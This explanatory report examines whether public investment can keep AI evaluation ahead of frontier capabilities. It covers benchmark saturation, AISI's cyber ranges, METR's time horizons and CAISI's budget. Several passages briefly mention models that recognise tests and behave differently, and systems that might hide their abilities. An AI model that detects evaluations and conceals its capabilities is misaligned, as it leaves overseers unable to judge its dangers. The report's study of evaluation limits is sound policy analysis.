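# Can public investment keep the evaluation of advanced AI ahead of its capabilities?

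## The argument that oversight must grow with capability

Evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator might ask a model several hundred virology questions, have it try to break into a simulated company network, or spend weeks trying to get around its refusals. Most of this work focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that drafts letters may also be able to write malicious code, and even its developers cannot tell from its design what it can do, so evaluators have to test it.

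Developers do much of the testing themselves, and since 2023 governments have done some too. Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It describes itself as the first state-backed organisation devoted to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. AISI mainly does pre-deployment testing, which means evaluating a model before its developer releases it. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which in 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

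A society's evaluation capacity is the staff, tests, computing power, access and time it has for evaluating advanced AI. Access means what an evaluator may use or see, which includes the unreleased model and perhaps a version without safeguards or the training records. Access depends on law or goodwill, so a government cannot simply buy it as it can staff and computers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model.

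Keeping ahead of AI means being able to tell whether a system is dangerous before a decision about it is due, with an error rate low enough for that decision. Evaluators do not need to understand a model completely or match it at its own tasks, but they must be right by a date that somebody else usually sets. The tolerable error rate varies greatly between decisions. A sloppy test may be good enough for releasing a better spelling checker, but not for releasing a model that might help a novice make a pathogen.

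### The pacing problem

Similar concerns long predate frontier models. *The Social Control of Technology* (Collingridge, 1980) described what later writers call the Collingridge dilemma. As *The Moral Check* (2026) restates it for frontier AI, a society can easily steer a young technology but cannot yet foresee its effects, and by the time those effects are clear, the technology is expensive and difficult to change. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011) added that technology was accelerating while the law, if anything, was slowing down, with legislatures gridlocked and courts slow. This mismatch, known as the pacing problem, leaves some issues under obsolete rules and others under none.

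In the introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which includes Marchant's chapter, Andrew Askland rejects the view that the gap may be inevitable and that people should learn to live with it. He argues that law applies principles to facts, and that people can neither choose nor apply those principles well if they have the facts wrong. The case for public evaluation builds on this argument, because a legislature does not have to move as fast as software if someone in the state always knows what the software can do.

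*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends the law's stability and resistance to fads, and warns that premature regulation may lock in early designs and stifle experiment. Most respondents on the expert panel for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) expected AI to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it within a decade, but one called the claim that regulation must lag "an old argument and not universally true". Neither point is a strong argument against evaluation, and legislators who want to wait for better evidence have more reason to fund its collection.

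However, evaluation can address only part of the pacing problem. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns AI that acts through robots and other machines, divides governance lag into observational, institutional and distributive parts. Evaluation helps with the observational part, but a state that sees a danger clearly may still take years to act.

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic proposed addressing the problem through measurement. They objected that governments track inflation and road traffic continuously but gathered facts about AI by occasionally convening experts, which was slow and haphazard. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about a question, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to detect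 changes. Their main example was face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred such systems and found large demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted continuous results instead of these periodic audits, both for deployed systems and for new capabilities still in the laboratory.

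They also wanted governments to do much of this in-house. Officials could then fit the measurements to their policies, and the state would gain staff able to analyse advanced technology and tools it could reuse as its questions changed. Otherwise, they predicted, the information gap between companies and governments would widen, surprises would lead to hurried lawmaking, and industry would fund measurement schemes that served its own interests. They also warned that their plan could fail if a government funded a measurement body with no connection to the officials who make decisions.

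An important difference between this plan and the institutes that governments have since built is pre-deployment testing, which requires privileged access to companies' internal work. Whittlestone and Clark said they were not asking for such access, and expected governments to examine what any ordinary customer could buy. Their 2021 proposal was cheap partly because it required so little of developers.

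### The premises

With frontier models in view, the argument for public investment runs as follows.

1. Good decisions about dangerous AI systems depend on knowing what those systems can do.
2. As capability grows, the necessary tests become more numerous, harder to build and more consequential when they go wrong.
3. An evaluator with fixed capacity therefore falls behind.
4. Private actors, left to themselves, supply too little independent evaluation.
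5. So the public should pay for it.

Both argument and practice support the first premise. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments need to know when to restrain AI before catastrophically dangerous systems exist, and that without visibility into development, a company could train and release such a system without officials knowing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over a hundred experts, reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because pre-deployment tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

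One objection to the premise is that governments routinely decide in ignorance, and must. This lowers the standard of proof for acting, but it doesn't remove the need to monitor capabilities. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": early action may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) concludes that public bodies cannot wait for definitive proof of every risk. A government might even regulate without any tests, for example by attaching duties to every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. But such thresholds have become less reliable, since developers can now improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Xavier's own framework starts with a standing function for monitoring capabilities, whose findings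 trigger stricter controls.

The second premise includes several claims. A general-purpose model needs many tests because it has so many uses, and it may need testing again when its developer refines it or gives it more computing power. The tests also get longer. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, and later models have far exceeded that figure. Longer tasks also mean more paid work for the skilled people whose speed or performance on the same tasks serves as the human baseline.

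Tests also become less useful as models improve. Leading benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) often reach saturation within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). At that point models do so well that the test no longer tells them apart or shows their limits, and the evaluator must pay to build a new one. Some models may also behave differently because they can recognise that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Another difficulty is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a certain class of software flaw. When another team gave the same model better tools and prompts,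 it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. An official who relied on the first result would have badly underestimated the model.

There are reasons to doubt this argument. Barnett and Thiergart allow that elicitation may get easier, since future models may need less help with tools, though they call this very uncertain. A government concerned with only a handful of catastrophic risks need not test everything a model can do. Some questions also get cheaper to answer as capability grows, because once a model plainly succeeds at a dangerous task, evaluators no longer need to investigate whether it can. But the expense mostly moves to testing whether the safeguards hold, and the budget for that has to grow with the harm a failure would do.

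The third premise seems to follow directly from the second. When the technology changes, staff need new skills as well as new tests, so an institution also bears the cost of retraining them. The premise's weak point is its assumption that capacity is fixed. A team that stays the same size gains capacity as its tools improve, and whether the tools can improve fast enough is an empirical question.

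On the fourth premise, Bengio and colleagues describe an ordinary market failure. Many of the harms from skimping on precautions fall on third parties rather than the company, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Outsiders are poorly placed to make up for this underinvestment, because companies hold internal systems more capable than anything on sale and disclose little about how they train them.

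The premise is easy to overstate, though. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and non-profit groups outside government, such as METR and Apollo Research, evaluate frontier models. Clear legal liability might also make companies buy more outside testing, but Bengio and colleagues think it uncertain whether existing liability law can handle AI harms, since they are hard to trace and responsibility is spread across many parties. The premise still holds as a claim about independence, because a developer may test its product very thoroughly and still have reasons to interpret an ambiguous result as reassuring.

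Even then, the conclusion does not strictly follow. The scarcity of independent evaluation shows that somebody outside the companies should fund it, but that need not be a government, and Sarma and colleagues address their recommendation to philanthropic funders as well. Even if the public should pay, it remains open who does the work and where the money comes from. A government may use taxes or a user fee, which is a charge on regulated companies that funds the agency reviewing their products. It may hire its own testers or use delegation, letting a company's employees or a private body do checks on the agency's behalf. Each arrangement puts independence at risk differently. The case for in-house testing rests on the advantages that Whittlestone and Clark listed, which are worth little if the testers cannot access the model.

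### How fast different methods degrade

A related argument is that some methods of governing AI degrade faster than others as capability rises. Liability law weakens early, because courts have more trouble determining who caused a harm as systems act more on their own. Control over computing power lasts longer because chips are physical objects that someone must make and house, but a cap limits capability less every year as better software gets more out of each chip. Industry self-regulation works tolerably well until competition becomes fierce. Auditing and testing degrade quickly, because a system's possible behaviours multiply as its abilities combine, while testers add tests more or less one at a time.

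If this is right, public investment in evaluation funds a method that loses effectiveness faster than most. However, nobody has measured these rates, and the point about testing assumes that testers must cover the full range of behaviour, but a decision usually depends on a small part of it.

The closest thing to evidence is Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which rates six arrangements for overseeing AI, ordered by how far the system's abilities exceed the overseer's. At the low end is software that helps American judges estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its workings are a trade secret, a problem that forced disclosure would mostly fix. At the high end are frontier models that detect tests and adjust to them. Even full access to such a model and its training logs would not establish what it will do. The pattern fits the idea that oversight degrades in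 kind as well as in amount. But one analyst did all the rating, and the most capable systems in the sample also have some of the weakest institutions around them. Rost acknowledges that the comparison cannot show whether the capability gap or the weak institutions cause the strain on oversight.

### A growth condition

How much money would it take to hold the line? Suppose that an adequate programme of evaluation has a known cost in some starting year. Let C be the factor by which that cost would grow each year if evaluators kept to the methods they started with. Let B be the yearly growth factor of the budget, and P the yearly growth factor of evaluation per pound, which better tools raise and dearer specialists lower. Capacity keeps up while

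B × P ≥ C

and the share of the needed capacity that an evaluator has after t years is its starting share multiplied by (B × P ÷ C)^t.

The following figures are invented to show how the condition behaves. The cost of adequate evaluation doubles every year, so C is 2, and the evaluator starts with everything it needs.

| Yearly growth | B × P | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
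| Budget × 1.3, productivity × 1.5 | 1.95 | 98% | 95% | 93% |
| Budget × 1.2, productivity × 1.2 | 1.44 | 72% | 52% | 37% |
| Neither grows | 1.00 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |

In the first row the gap opens so slowly that readers of an annual report might miss it. In the second row the budget and output per pound each grow by a fifth every year, which most ministries would consider respectable, but after three years the evaluator has only 37% of the capacity it needs. To keep up with need, the budget would have to grow by two thirds a year if productivity grew by a factor of 1.2, or by a third if productivity grew by a factor of 1.5. A finance minister should therefore care at least as much about P as about B, and P depends largely on how much of the work evaluators can automate.

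The condition concerns only growth. An evaluator that starts with half of what it needs and then exactly meets the condition will still have half of what it needs. It can catch up only during a period in which B × P exceeds C. Having 37% of the needed capacity also does not mean that the evaluator misses 63% of the dangers, because what it misses depends on which tests it drops. A sensible institute drops its least important tests first, but an institute can also be unlucky and drop a test that would have mattered.

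### Shortfalls of money, time and knowledge

The growth condition covers only a shortage of money, where evaluators know which tests to run and have time to run them but cannot afford them all. Evaluators can also fall short in other ways.

Even when tests exist and the budget would cover them, evaluators can run out of time to run them before a decision is made. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve markedly from month to month while major legislation takes years, and Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s. Money helps a little, because an institute can run tests side by side and keep staff in reserve. But it cannot shorten a six-week study of novices in a laboratory to one week or get the model from the developer sooner. Getting access earlier or delaying the release would help more.

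A shortfall of knowledge exists when nobody yet knows how to test for something. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold that evaluations can establish the minimum a model can do but not the maximum, because better elicitation may always uncover more. They also see no way, even in theory, to establish what an autonomous system would be inclined to do in situations it has not met. In their view, more thorough testing of the present kind, which infers abilities from observed behaviour, would remove neither limit. AISI said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

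Developers' safety frameworks often rely on "precursor" capabilities, milder abilities that should appear before dangerous ones and warn of them. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this warning can fail, which can look alike from outside. The dangerous ability may follow its precursor sooner than expected and appear between scheduled tests. More frequent tests would fix that, and a bigger budget would pay for them. Or the two abilities may appear together, in which case testing more often would not help.

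The value of the growth condition therefore depends on the type of danger. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluation could work in principle, provided that evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities and that nobody steals the model. Money helps here because evaluators and attackers are competing on effort. For a system that might pursue its own aims and hide what it can do, the budget can pay for research, but that research may not produce a test. Until it does, nobody can put a price on adequately evaluating such a system or assign a figure to C.

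## How tests wear out as models improve

Models were scoring near the top of tests well before governments began to evaluate AI. When models mastered GLUE, a set of language tasks, researchers replaced it with the harder SuperGLUE, and models beat human scores on that within eighteen months. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats this as an economic problem. It argues that a test loses value much as machinery does, but that each replacement costs more than the last and few people can build one.

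### The Benchmark Ceiling model

A test consists of items, such as questions or tasks. An item that every model fails is as useless for telling models apart as one that every model passes. Esposito and Zhang therefore define the validity of a test as a sum over its items:

validity = Σ weight × f(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

The function f peaks at zero, where an item's difficulty matches the capability of the best models, and falls on both sides. The weight reflects how much an item matters to whoever uses the result. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the item has become, perhaps because it leaked into training data or developers tuned their models to that style of question.

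Suppose that f(x) = exp(−x²/2) and that a test has three items of difficulty 0, 1 and 2, each with a weight of 1. Suppose also that nobody has seen the items. The table shows what each item contributes as capability rises, rounded to two decimal places.

| Capability | Item of difficulty 0 | Item of difficulty 1 | Item of difficulty 2 | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 2.21 |
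| 2 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

The test loses validity slowly at first and then quickly. By capability 4 it has lost 93% of its validity, and the hardest item supplies nearly all of what remains. Esposito and Zhang treat a model's score as its true quality, plus any bias in the test, plus random noise divided by validity. The noise is therefore fifteen times as large at capability 4 as at capability 1, and a weaker model could easily outscore a stronger one. A single new item of difficulty 4 would bring validity back to 1.15, but would restore only half as much if it had an exposure of 0.5.

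The formula measures only how well a test separates models. A saturated test can still show whether any model can do a particular dangerous thing, but not how much more the models can do.

### Why replacement gets dearer

A new test item has to be close to the limit of what models can do, so its author has to be able to work at that level. Esposito and Zhang think such authors need deep knowledge of a field, judgement that nobody can write down as rules, a sense of how models fail, and some skill in designing tests. Few people have all four. Hiring ten thousand people with less expertise would produce many easy and moderately difficult items, which no longer separate the best models. Esposito and Zhang therefore assume that the cost of an item rises with its difficulty, at an increasing rate.

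The paper's assumption doesn't determine whether a budget can keep up. The growth condition in the previous section depends on the percentage by which costs grow each year, and a cost curve can keep getting steeper while its percentage growth falls. Suppose cost rises with the square of difficulty, which satisfies the assumption, and capability rises by one unit a year. An item then costs 21% more as capability goes from 10 to 11 but only 10% more as it goes from 20 to 21, so a budget growing by 15% a year would fall behind at first and later catch up. If each extra unit of difficulty instead doubled the cost, which also satisfies the assumption, the same budget would never catch up.

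Esposito and Zhang draw their evidence from wages at micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. Their data cover more than a thousand people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15 to 25% more per hour at micro1 than in their main jobs, and those with the hardest tasks and rarest credentials earned 35 to 50% more. After controlling for field, credentials and experience, Esposito and Zhang found that the pay premium was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

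But micro1 sells expert labour, so it gains if buyers believe that labour is scarce. Even if its figures are accurate, a public agency could afford to pay experts 50% more per hour. Wages at a single point in time also do not show whether new test items become more expensive as models improve. Items might, if hard ones take many more hours to write, but hourly rates do not measure that.

The argument that private producers will spend too little on tests is stronger. A good test benefits regulators, customers, researchers and the public, but its maker bears the cost and captures only a fraction of the benefit. Suppose a test's value to society, in millions of dollars, is ten times the square root of the millions spent on it. Society does best if the maker spends $25 million, which creates $50 million in value, but a maker who captures a fifth of the value does best by spending only $1 million.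 The size of this gap depends on the invented numbers, but there will be some gap whenever the maker captures less than the full value.

Companies also have a reason to supply the wrong tests, because a developer that influences a benchmark can favour the abilities its own products excel at and leave out the rest. Esposito and Zhang recommend public or quasi-public funding for tests whose live items stay secret, under independent management that publishes its methods. Secrecy limits the items' exposure, but outsiders then cannot check them and have to trust the institution, so its independence is important.

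### Hard questions that cost little

Making a test harder adds least to its cost when the answers are easy to check. For example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and ask a model to factor the product. Longer primes make the problem harder at almost no extra cost, and the tester can check the answer with one multiplication.

Security testers get a similar supply of fresh problems because people keep finding new flaws in software. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting such flaws. It scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The score may have dropped because the model had less exposure to the new flaws, because they were harder, or both. Either way, the rebuilt test could again show a limit, and its makers did not have to invent the problems. They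 will have to rebuild it again once accounts of those flaws reach the training data.

AI models have solved hard mathematics problems faster than forecasters expected. Tier 4 of the FrontierMath benchmark contains 50 problems that take most mathematicians several weeks, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), and OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on them. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd puts the best FrontierMath result at 94% by September 2026. He had been more bullish than most forecasters, yet had predicted only 32% for the end of the year. Scores also rose quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that humans can solve. Every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched, as R&D World reports, and Astra later reached 99.9%.

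Few people could have written the Tier 4 problems, so they fit Esposito and Zhang's account well. The next step may be cheaper. Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, also runs a benchmark of open problems that mathematicians had already posed for their own reasons, and a computer can check some of the answers. But evaluators cannot set the difficulty of an open problem, and a problem that no model solves does little to distinguish between models.

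Grading becomes expensive again when checking the answers takes judgement. In November 2026, Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, so the test can still measure a lot of improvement. But someone had to grade the answers by hand, and would have to do so again for every new model.

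### AISI's simulated networks

Hacking tests are easy to score, since a break-in either works or fails, but it is expensive to build something for the model to break into. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks, built by experts, in which an attacker must complete a chain of steps starting from first access.

One of these ranges, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The later version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts.

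AISI responded with harder ranges. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Earlier ranges contained a weakness planted for the model to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy was meant to show whether a model could break into a network without a planted weakness.

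The range simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Windows domains for corporate, management and research work, with protections that include encrypted internal traffic, single sign-on and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The model starts on an attacker's computer connected to the network, with no password for any company account. It is told to recover the stored, scrambled password of the research domain's chief administrator, which would give it control of the Windows machines there, and it gets no further guidance.

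On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models devised and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

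The report lists many caveats. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same behaviour. The network had automated protection on its machines but no people or AI responding to the intrusion. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows defences that did not work well inside the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The company had no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment found in real networks. A misconfigured router also let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

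Most of these points made the task easier than attacking a well-run company, and the router error removed a stage that AISI had meant to include. Other choices may have held the models back, since better tools, a larger budget or a human partner could improve the results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, found no successful attacks by that model on "fully hardened targets". The two findings may be compatible, because a network with no active defenders is not fully hardened, but an official who read only one would have a quite different picture of the model.

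For the economics of testing, how quickly a test stops being informative matters more than exactly how skilled the models are. Zero Energy went from too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol to too easy for GPT-6 Astra. A test item is most informative when a model solves it half the time, and no tested model did that on Zero Energy. Success rate now doesn't distinguish the two Astra models, although time and cost still do. The Last Ones, by contrast, showed intermediate results as models improved.

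Models also improve while a test is being built. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, faster than its earlier estimate of every 8 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Newer models then overtook that trend. If a cyber range takes five months to build, its designers have to aim at tasks about twice as long as models can complete when work begins, just to match the frontier when it opens. A range meant to stay useful for a year has to be harder still, and its designers have no model capable enough to test it.

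Running the models accounts for very little of the expense. At the median prices, all 23 successful runs on Zero Energy would cost under $7,000. If only five people spent the five months building it, AISI paid for more than two years of skilled work. Running costs vary a good deal between tests, and a single standard run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,098. But the price of running models is falling, unlike the price of hiring a specialist who can design a secure network.

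### METR's time horizon

If every test wears out, evaluators need a measure that carries over from one test to the next. METR introduced one, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), partly because individual benchmarks saturate faster and faster. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a set success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long those tasks take people.

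METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in its collection, then has the model attempt the tasks. It fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length, and the horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. A horizon of twelve hours means that the model would succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert twelve hours, though the model may finish them much sooner. For somebody who needs reliable work, the 80% horizon, which is shorter, is more useful.

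The horizon has grown very fast. Ajeya Cotra of METR reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. In January 2026 Cotra had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. METR published new results on 20 November 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts the horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year.

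In January, METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It acknowledges that it had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. The additions narrowed the uncertainty in its estimate for Opus 4.5, lowering the upper bound from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the estimate for the later Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Once a model passes nearly every task, too few failures remain to estimate the task length at which it would fail half the time.

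Model capabilities are still difficult to measure. In the title of its November update, METR says that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR also skips some models because it lacks the capacity to test them all. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the most capable models in existence, METR (2026) examined it and judged it a substantial step above an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers. The evidence for that judgement was thin. It came mainly from one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and from Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview. METR worked without pay, and Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the summary.

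A deeper doubt is whether human working time is a consistent measure of how hard tasks are for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 models, without assuming that each doubling of human working time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took humans longer were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As a result, part of the early growth in the time horizon overstated the growth in ability. Outside that range, the relation was close to what METR assumes, so the finding affects recent estimates less, because they concern much longer tasks.

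### The price of human baselines

Measuring a model's time horizon requires human baselines, which become expensive as tasks lengthen. If an evaluator has 50 tasks, asks three people to attempt each one because experts differ in speed, and pays them $100 an hour, the baselines cost $15,000 for every hour the average attempt takes. The hourly rate is invented, but the cost would grow with task length in the same way at other rates.

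| Length of each task | Hours per person | Cost of baselines |
|---|---|---|
| A working day | 8 | $120,000 |
| A working week | 40 | $600,000 |
| A working month | 167 | about $2.5 million |
| A working year | 2,000 | $30 million |

These sums exclude the cost of the evaluator's permanent staff and of people who give up halfway. If task lengths kept pace with a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, the total would grow tenfold a year, far more than the doubling in the earlier example of the growth condition. No realistic increase in budget or productivity would match that. With the same doubling time, the horizon would grow from one working week to one working month in about seven months.

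Even a well-funded evaluator would run out of time. Timing an expert on a year's work takes at least about a year, and by then the horizon would have grown tenfold and the tasks would be far too easy. METR avoids the delay by estimating the times for long tasks, but any error in an estimate carries over into the horizon. An evaluator could also use fewer people or fewer tasks, but the intervals would be wider.

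Some questions need no human baseline. AISI could report that a model had broken into Zero Energy without knowing how long it would take a human team. Evaluators can keep costs down by reserving baselines for questions about human work, such as how much of a developer's research a model could take over, and using pass-or-fail tests for specific dangers. But they would get less warning, because pass-or-fail tests lack the common scale that shows a trend before a model passes.

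### Gains after release

So far the cost of testing has depended on the model the developer hands over. But users can make a released model more capable without changing it, by adding tools or giving it more computing power. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that such gains weaken any oversight system that relies mainly on tests before release.

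Extra computing power lets a model reason for longer, make many attempts and combine the results. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique of this kind that let a small, freely downloadable model match much larger reasoning models. AISI based its February estimate of cyber progress on runs of at most 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. But the median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. An evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million could have recorded a failure.

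Prices determine who can afford such budgets. A range test of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an openly available Chinese model, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The cheaper model may not be as good, but whenever the price of a given ability falls, an attacker can make more attempts for the same money, even if nobody has released a stronger model.

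Tools and software built around a model, known as scaffolding, can add as much. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first system of its kind to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Goemans and colleagues suggest that the best models gain most from elaborate scaffolding, since weak models cannot make much use of it. Once someone has found a good design, others can copy it freely.

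All this multiplies the number of systems an evaluator might have to test. Five kinds of scaffolding, four computing budgets and three levels of access to specialist data make 60 combinations. Running each one 12 times on a range like Zero Energy would cost about $121,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, compared with about $2,000 for a single combination. An evaluator could try to test only the strongest combination, but it would have to know which one that was, and the strongest scaffolding for a model may not exist until months after the model's release.

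Goemans and colleagues propose that evaluators test what a person with given resources could get out of a model within a given time, rather than look for the most it could ever do. A test for a lone criminal with $1,000 would then differ from a test for a hostile state. This keeps the number of combinations manageable, but evaluators have to repeat the tests as prices fall and tools improve, for as long as people use the model. Goemans and colleagues accept that progress in the underlying models still matters and that tests before release remain useful. Some of them work for a developer, which might welcome a shift of attention towards cloud providers and the companies that build on its models, but their examples do not depend on that interest.

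Some gains come from assets that ordinary testers lack, such as classified software vulnerabilities, data on enhanced pathogens or military hardware. Goemans and colleagues say that outsiders can hardly estimate how much these would add. A developer cannot test its model with material it is not allowed to see, so only evaluators working with a state's security services can find out what a model could do with that state's secrets.

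## What a national evaluation centre costs

Only a government body can test a model against a state's secrets, and most of the cost of such a body is salaries. In May 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published an estimate of what CAISI would need to keep advances in AI from surprising the government. It listed the tasks that the Trump administration had assigned to the centre, most of them in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and estimated the staff and other spending each would take. It also consulted people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its numbers with staffing at AISI and similar bodies. It concluded that CAISI, which had about $15 million at the time, would need $26 million a year to run as a limited centre and $84 million to do everything on the list.

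The limited centre could test new American and foreign models for the gravest risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and write basic standards. It would have little time for intelligence agencies, industry or other governments. The fully equipped centre would run many more tests, more often. The extra frequency is probably the most valuable part of the upgrade for keeping ahead of capabilities, because developers release new models between rounds of tests.

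### How $52 million becomes $84 million

The Institute starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the federal government's general pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8, a ratio from the budget of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to cover the other internal costs of employing someone. This gives a cost of about $350,000 a year for each technical employee. The Institute uses the same rate for everyone, and acknowledges that this overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

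It then sorts the tasks into four lines of work. The last column of the table gives a rough headcount for each line, which is its cost divided by $350,000, assuming that all of the cost is for staff.

| Line of work | Cost per year | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
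| Distributing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | 149 |

For comparison, AISI has over a hundred technical staff, according to its parent department, DSIT (2026).

The centre also needs managers and support staff, one for every six to ten technical employees. The Institute adds 10% to staff costs for other overheads. It then adds 10% of the new total for contracts and grants, and 8% of that same total for computing power.

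| Running total, in millions | One support worker per ten technical staff | One per six |
|---|---|---|
| Four lines of work | $52.0 | $52.0 |
| With support staff | $57.2 | $60.7 |
| With overheads | $62.9 | $66.7 |
| With contracts and grants | $69.2 | $73.4 |
| With computing | $74.2 | $78.7 |

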